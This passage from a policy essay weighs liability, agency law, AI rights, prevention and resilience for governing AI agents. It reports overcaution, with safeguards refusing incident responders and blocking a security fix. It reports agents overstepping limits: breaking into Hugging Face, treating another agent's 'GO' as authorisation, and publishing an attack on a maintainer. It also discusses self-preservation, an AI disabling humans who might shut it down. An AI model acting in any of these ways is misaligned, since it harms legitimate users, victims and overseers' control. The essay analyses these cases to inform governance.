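A software registry, a bank or a code-sharing site can check an agent's request without knowing who sent the agent. In the AISI case, the maintainer did this by reading the code and refusing it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the same agent's code opened it in a sealed environment, where it could do no damage. AISI acknowledges that the margin of safety was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Lemieux and Abouzeid name account checks at registries and code-sharing sites among the least resource-intensive ways to interrupt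 such an attack.

Agents also need a way to check one another. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because its task did not cover harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. OpenAI is training its models to distrust such instructions. A stronger check would have the system receiving a request require a signed credential that names the agent's principal and lists what the agent may do.

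A victim's ability to block an attack does not make the attack the victim's fault. Lemieux and Abouzeid separate ability from fault, and say that any legal duty on a platform or a target would need its own basis. Otherwise a developer could shift the consequences of its own carelessness onto every small website its agents might visit.

### When threatening the principal works

These controls cost money, and most of the benefit goes to potential victims, as it does when a chatbot company prevents fraud by its users. A principal may therefore skip the controls unless the law makes it pay for the harm. The threat of liability suits OpenAI and Anthropic, which are easy to find, could pay for break-ins like these and, by their own accounts, could have prevented them.

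Other principals are harder to threaten. In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents, published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The operator was anonymous, so the maintainer had nobody to sue until the operator came forward. Penalising the agent instead looks unpromising so far, because sanctions did not stop the main offender in the simulated town.

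The common law of agency covers people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. An agent must be loyal to the principal, the person or organisation they act for, and follow the principal's instructions. The principal is often liable for what the agent does as part of the job. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) uses this law and the economics of delegation to identify three problems with AI agents. The agent may have information about its work that the principal lacks. It has discretion, because no instruction covers every case. It also may not be loyal. A travel-booking program told to find a cheap flight might favour airlines that pay its developer.

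Employers usually handle these problems with incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these will work well for AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act at great speed and scale. A bonus or the threat of dismissal may have no effect on an agent, and no manager could have read the 70,000 messages on OpenAI's board as they appeared. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure based on three principles. Agents should serve interests beyond those of the immediate user (inclusivity), people should be able to see what agents do and for whom (visibility), and the law should allocate responsibility for the harm agents cause (liability).

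Visibility supports both prevention and deterrence. A record of an agent's actions lets its principal stop it before it causes harm, and lets a court identify the principal if nobody stops it. Without visibility, liability would fall mostly on developers who report their own incidents, giving them a reason to stop reporting.

### Which agent did it?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a homeowner who lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

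Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law might need to establish for AI agents. "Thin" identity links each action to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the agent that misbehaved can be penalized. Thick identity is harder to establish for software than for people, because copies of an agent can split, merge and vanish.

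They argue that thin identity is not enough. The principal may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Even a rich and careful principal often can't predict what an agent will do, and watching every decision would cost more than the agent is worth. Punishing such a principal deters nothing, they say, because the principal had no practical precaution to take. They compare punishing only the principal to a law that punished only Walmart when one of its employees committed a murder. The employee knows what is planned and can prevent it at no cost, so the law needs to threaten the employee too.

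The argument is right about precautions but leaves out the decision to use the agent at all. Suppose an agent saves a firm $100,000 a year and does $150,000 of harm to other people that supervision can't prevent. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for the harm however careful it was, so it will stop using the agent, which prevents the harm. The argument is stronger if the agent saves $200,000, because the firm will pay the damages and keep using the agent, and a threat that influenced the agent directly might prevent harm that the firm can't.

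Each organisation in the 2026 incidents listed practical steps it had not taken, so the incidents do not show that careful principals cannot prevent harm. It may become common for an agent to cause serious harm even though its principal did everything reasonable, but that is not yet a reason to relax the duties on principals.

### Companies run by agents

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to provide both kinds of identity. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. Identifiable humans would own it and AI agents would run it. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and an action would legally count as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The manager could pass limited permissions to other agents.

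The owner's name provides thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to develop from competition for resources. Agents need computing power and money to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would hold both, so its managers would have reason to share control only with agents that shared their goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. A surviving A-corp would behave like a single actor with resources to lose, and would avoid harming people because paying damages would use up those resources.

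Whether that would work depends on whether agents care about the A-corp's future. Anthropic's models spent 10 to 34 hours on a single exercise, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond it. An agent that ignores everything else to capture one answer may spend the A-corp's money with the same disregard. Selection could eventually remove badly run A-corps, but this would do little for the people they had already harmed.

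Limited liability could also reproduce the judgment-proof problem. An A-corp with few assets has little to lose from a large claim, and its owner could keep its assets low by withdrawing the profits or spreading the work over many small A-corps.

The proposal has a partial answer, since owners could still be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted. But A-corps are meant to deal with harm that no owner could have prevented, and in those cases the victim can collect only what the company holds. Losing the whole company might still matter to an agent whose plans depended on it, perhaps more than the company's bank balance suggests, though less if a copy of the agent with the same goals were running another company.

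Requiring minimum assets or insurance would make the threat more credible, but it would have the same drawbacks as it does for human-run firms. The law professor Lynn LoPucki goes further and argues that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that a registered A-corp makes crime easier to trace. That is true only of agents that register, so governments would have to deny unregistered agents something they need, such as computing power or access to markets.

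### Rights for AI systems

An A-corp ultimately belongs to people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars behind the A-corp, propose giving legal rights to AI systems themselves. Their proposal is for future systems that can pursue long-term plans and whose goals conflict with human ones. They argue for these rights on the grounds of human safety, not the systems' welfare.

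They model the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 2 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a side that attacks alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Humans might shut down an AI system they fear, and the system, expecting this, would have reason to disable them first.

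Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be harmed needlessly, like the protection some animals have, would do little to change this. They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies can. Both sides could then profit from many small trades over a long period, and war would end the trade. If future trade is worth another 5 to each side, a side whose opponent stays peaceful gets 7 by staying peaceful too and 3 by attacking. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, so each side must also trust the other to keep the peace.

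An AI system that will be shut down or retrained whatever it does has no reason to behave well, which weakens any threat against it. Under the proposal, the system could own property and make contracts, so it would have something to lose by behaving badly. These rights would also let people offer it rewards, which may be easier to make credible than punishments.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against legal personhood for machines in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), on the grounds that people could use artificial legal persons to escape their own liability, leaving victims with nobody they could effectively hold to account. This objection has some force for today's agents, which people own and direct. It is weaker for Salib and Goldstein's future systems, which they assume no human fully controls, though courts would have to distinguish between the two kinds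 of system.

The gains from trade may also not last. If an AI system could eventually do for itself, at lower cost, everything people do for it, peace would be worth less to it, and the 5 in the example might shrink to nothing. Economists would reply that trade can benefit even a party that is better at everything, because its time is limited. But that doesn't guarantee people a good price for their work, and it doesn't protect them if the system could take the land and energy they live on.

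Peaceful trade could also be dangerous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy and government as AI systems replaced them, without any attack. Property rights might speed this up by letting the systems accumulate wealth in their own names. A legislature could cap what they own, but a low cap would leave them with little to lose. It could also repeal the rights if the experiment went badly, but taking the systems' property would be the kind of hostile move that the rights were meant to make unnecessary. The prospect of losing its property would also give a system a reason to act first.

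## What prevention costs and when deterrence is better

Preventive controls work on people whom threats don't deter, but they also affect everybody else. A classifier that refuses to write phishing emails may stop a fraudster, but it may also stop a bank employee who needs examples to train the staff. A law against fraud doesn't hinder the employee. Honest users far outnumber dishonest ones, so small burdens on each honest user can add up to more than the harm prevented.

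### The case for waiting until harm occurs

The main argument for punishing people afterwards is that they often know better than the state which acts are dangerous. Shavell gives the example of an exposed live wire. If officials don't know how likely anyone is to step on it, they can't set a sensible fine for leaving it there. They can still make the owner pay if somebody gets hurt, and the owner, who knows how many people walk past, can decide whether to cover it. Similarly, if officials can't tell which people carrying guns will threaten someone, it may be better to punish those who do than to stop everyone from carrying one.

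An AI company has the same difficulty when a user asks how a piece of malicious software works. The company can't tell from the question alone whether the user wants to remove the software from a client's computers or install it on a stranger's. If it refuses everyone who asks, it will mostly be refusing people who meant no harm.

Waiting for harm also means far fewer cases, because most dangerous acts hurt nobody. Shavell guesses that if the law pursued all the careless behaviour that could lead to an injury suit, it would face at least a thousand times as many cases. In a simple model in Garoupa and Obidzinski's *The Scope of Punishment*, penalties for acts and penalties for harm are equally good at deterring offenders who are indifferent to risk, but penalties for acts punish more people. Suppose 1,000 firms each take a risk that has a 10% chance of doing $1,000 of damage. Fining every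 firm $100 takes 1,000 cases. A $1,000 fine for only the firms that cause damage gives each firm the same expected fine of $100, but takes about 100 cases.

Victims also do much of the investigating. Someone hit by an object falling from a crane can usually find out whose crane it was, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to sue and produce evidence. The court can then examine something that actually happened and hear from the accused, whereas a user blocked by a classifier usually gets no hearing.

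These arguments are strong when the actor is easy to find and can pay, money can repair most of the harm, and harmful and harmless acts look alike beforehand. An accountancy firm that uses AI to prepare tax returns is an example. A mistake may cost a client thousands of dollars, but the client knows whom to sue and the firm can pay. Requiring a regulator to approve each use of AI in advance would delay a lot of useful work to prevent errors the firm already has reason to avoid.

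Prevention is the better choice when the state knows more about the danger than the actor does. Shavell's example is an insecticide that causes cancer. The threat of a penalty is useless if the people spraying it don't know of the danger, but the state could ban the product or simply warn them. Similarly, if an AI developer's tests show that a model gives real help with nerve agents before any of its business customers have noticed, it makes little sense to wait for harm to reveal the danger.

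Early intervention can also target only the clearest dangers, as fire codes do. An AI company can block instructions for making a nerve agent without blocking most questions about chemistry.

### A million false alarms

As with warnings to the police, most alarms will be false if malicious users are rare, even when the detector is very accurate. Suppose an AI service has one billion users, and one in 100,000 is malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

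There are 10,000 malicious users, and the detector catches 9,900 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990,000 users, or 999,990 people. In total it flags about 1,010,000 users, fewer than 1% of whom are malicious.

There are about 101 false alarms for each malicious user caught, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the company does to the users it flags. If it only refuses one request, and a mistaken refusal costs an honest user $5 of time, the false alarms cost about $505 per malicious user caught. That is cheap if the average malicious user would have stolen $2,000. If the company closes accounts instead, and losing one costs an honest user $2,000, the figure rises to about $202,000.

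A second check can greatly reduce that cost. The table is based on the assumption that this check covers only the users already flagged and recognises 99% of the malicious ones among them.

| | Malicious users caught | Honest users flagged | Share malicious | Cost of mistaken closures per malicious user caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 9,900 | 999,990 | 1% | $202,000 |
| Second check clears 90% of honest users | 9,801 | 99,999 | 9% | $20,400 |
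| Second check clears 99.9% of honest users | 9,801 | 1,000 | 91% | $204 |

The last row is based on a second check that is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. If both checks examine the same conversation, their mistakes are probably related, since a crime novel that misled the software may also mislead a human reader. The mistakes would be less related if the second check used different evidence, such as proof that the user works for a security firm.

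At ten minutes a case, the second check would take about 168,000 hours to review 1,010,000 users, or roughly a year's work for 100 people. It also lets 199 malicious users escape, up from 100. This increase matters little if the misuse is petty fraud, but a good deal if it involves weapons.

Searching a smaller group often helps more. If one million users ask about dangerous pathogens and 1,000 of them are malicious, the same detector flags 990 malicious users and 999 honest ones, so about half of its alarms are correct.

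### Refusing the defenders

Security researchers are especially likely to set off false alarms, because defending a system often requires the same knowledge as attacking it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse records of the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because, Hugging Face said, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

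Hugging Face used that model to do in hours an analysis that would normally take days. The refusals still delayed it during an attack, and a company with less experience running its own models might have been delayed much longer. The attackers faced no such obstacle, since OpenAI had removed many of its usual safeguards for the test.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) suggests that this was not an isolated failure. The study analysed 2,390 prompts from an authorised cyber defence competition, all with a legitimate purpose. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests that contained security-sensitive terms as plainly worded ones. The most critical defensive tasks had the highest refusal rates.

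Telling the model that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. Such a statement deserves little weight, because an attacker can type it too. But if honest explanations lead to more refusals, defenders will learn to hide what they are doing, which will make their requests look even more like an attacker's.

Ordinary developers can have the same trouble. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic's coding tool found a security flaw in the blogger's own product, and then its safeguards interrupted the one-line fix. To apply for an exemption, the blogger would have had to show identification, wait several business days and give up any special limits on how long Anthropic kept the data. This is one angry customer's account, but Anthropic says that patching known flaws needs no approval, so its filters may be blocking work that its policy allows.

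Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for verified security professionals have only partly solved this problem. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian report, describes complaints from verified users that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, points out that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. If a model will find flaws but not test them, the researcher usually can't use it to confirm which ones are dangerous.

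There is less evidence on biologists. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its new classifiers, aimed at chemical and biological weapons, raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A version from January 2026 refused 0.05% of traffic. These averages suggest that most users are rarely refused, but they could hide frequent refusals for a few. If one request in 10,000 came from a virologist and the classifier refused all of those requests, the overall rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. Companies could settle the question by publishing separate refusal rates for working biologists. OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations, so a virologist working alone has no obvious way round a mistaken refusal.

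*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) argues that defenders now put up with these restrictions without getting a better model in return, because open-weight models have nearly caught up. Bianco, who writes for the security company Cisco Talos, advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready. This advice is sensible whether or not the gap has closed. Bianco's claim that the restrictions don't hinder attackers goes too far, because some attackers still use commercial models and lose time to refusals and bans.

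### Where blocked misuse goes

Research on ordinary crime suggests that blocking crime in one place rarely moves all of it elsewhere. This matters for AI safeguards, which would burden defenders and prevent nothing if every attacker switched to another model. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder, such as locks, lighting and cameras. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the 574 observations. In 27%, crime that the measure had not targeted fell, perhaps because offenders didn't know where the measure stopped. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the original reduction.

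In 1980, for example, after a change in traffic law, West German police began fining motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet. Anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse now risked attracting attention unless they had a helmet with them. Pat Mayhew, Ronald Clarke and David Elliott, in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (1989), reported that motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to 54,000 in 1986, while car thefts rose by only about 6,000. Most people who would have stolen a motorcycle evidently did not want a vehicle badly enough to learn a different kind of theft.

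Displacement is probably easier online, where trying another website takes seconds. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two abusive communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit, a discussion site, acted against them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. But in one of them, the people who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before. A ban can therefore leave a smaller, more determined group that is harder to watch.

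There is little good evidence about AI itself. Bianco writes that state-sponsored hackers moved to models on their own machines after AI companies banned them, but gives no figures. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how malicious people use AI. It is easier to document when lawful users move to local models, because they talk about it. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the security firm Crowdfense, told InternetUA that his colleagues look for flaws and write exploits on local models. They did this partly for secrecy, since an undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so refusals do not fully explain the move.

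Counting the people who switch to another model also overstates how much of a safeguard's benefit is lost if that model is worse. If 60 of 100 blocked fraudsters move to a weaker model and steal half as much as before, losses fall by 70%, compared with 40% if the other model is just as good. The benefit of a safeguard on a leading model therefore shrinks as open-weight models improve, while the burden on honest users stays the same.

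### Watching everyone

When people who are blocked from one tool switch to another, there is pressure to extend prevention to every tool, and eventually to the people who might use them. Bostrom imagines an extreme version, a "high-tech panopticon" meant to stop the few people who would use a cheap means of mass destruction. Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He presents this as a way to think about the problem and does not propose building it now.

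False alarms alone would make such a system oppressive. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would investigate about 8,000 innocent people a day in a world of eight billion, or nearly three million a year. Even people it never flagged would have no private conversations.

The objection from liberty would remain even if the software made no mistakes. Hart valued a system in which people can avoid punishment by their own choices. Police who act on a prediction take away that choice, because the person might have changed their mind. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also argues that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are beliefs of this kind, since there are no comparable past events to count and forecasters often disagree by orders of magnitude.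 The essay directs this argument at rules such as licences for building AI models, but the argument applies much more strongly to recording everyone's life.

A defender of Bostrom can reply that his scenario removes the controversy, because hardly anyone could reasonably deny the danger if people could level a city with kitchen equipment. This is a good reply to someone who would rule out such policing in all circumstances. It helps less in deciding when to start, because the first proof of the danger might be the destruction of a city. Bostrom discusses building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it switched off, but he accepts that this is itself a risk. A later government could switch it on for its own purposes, and opponents whose every word the system recorded might never be able to remove that government. The possibility of irreversible harm is therefore a reason against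 building the system as well as for it.

States already restrict people they have no reason to suspect. Airports search every passenger, and most people accept this, but the search takes a few minutes, covers a short list of objects, and doesn't affect anyone who isn't flying. Many AI safeguards are more like an airport search than like Bostrom's panopticon. Refusing to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious has almost no effect on most people, and a DNA supplier that checks orders learns nothing about its customers' private lives. Bostrom himself allows that a society might instead keep the dangerous technology or its materials out of people's hands, which would restrict far less of what they do. The liberty objection is strongest against open-ended monitoring of people and fairly weak against withholding a few dangerous things.

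### Preparing to absorb the harm

Society can also prepare for the misuse that neither threats nor barriers prevent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that don't depend on making every model safe or keeping models away from dangerous people, though they still see safer models as part of the answer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also argued that modifying AI systems and restricting access to them would not be enough.

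The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines resilience, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Resilience involves acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. The essay's examples include early warning systems, legal protection for researchers, and incentives for software developers to use AI to defend their products.

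Suppose ten cyberattacks a year succeed against a country's hospitals, and each costs $20 million. A safeguard that halves the number of attacks saves $100 million. Reliable backups that cut the cost of each attack by 80% save $160 million, and both measures together save $180 million. The backups work equally well if attackers switch from a commercial chatbot to an open-weight model or to no AI at all, and they don't require AI models to refuse any requests.

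Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for work on resilience. A pledge of that size makes it harder to call resilience neglected, though how much the money improves safety depends on what the foundation funds.

Some ways of building resilience conflict with prevention. Defenders benefit from wide access to strong models, as Hugging Face did, but attackers can use the same models. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay concedes that promoting competition and open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It recommends pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently from what it predicts. Changing course would be difficult after an open release, because nobody can undo one.

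The most serious objection is that resilience does not suit irreversible harms. Backups can restore a hospital's records after an attack, but they don't help people who have died. Marchant and Stevens use resilience to describe systems, so a society can be resilient in their sense even after losing thousands of people, provided it keeps all its essential functions. The objection applies to smaller harms too. If a student circulates a fake nude image of a girl, the school may carry on much as before while she lives with the consequences for years.

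Supporters can answer that preparation also reduces the number of people who suffer irreversible harm. In an outbreak that starts with one case and doubles every five days, more than a million people will have caught the disease after 100 days. If health officials detect and contain the outbreak after 50 days, the number is about 1,000. Good monitoring could therefore save many lives without stopping the attack. It might also discourage an attacker who wants mass casualties and no longer expects to cause them, which would be deterrence by denial.

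But this answer depends on having enough time and an effective response, and a faster or better hidden disease might allow neither. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a plan for American biosecurity that combines resilience with prevention, detection, attribution and response. The preventive part includes rules for AI models and the screening of DNA orders.
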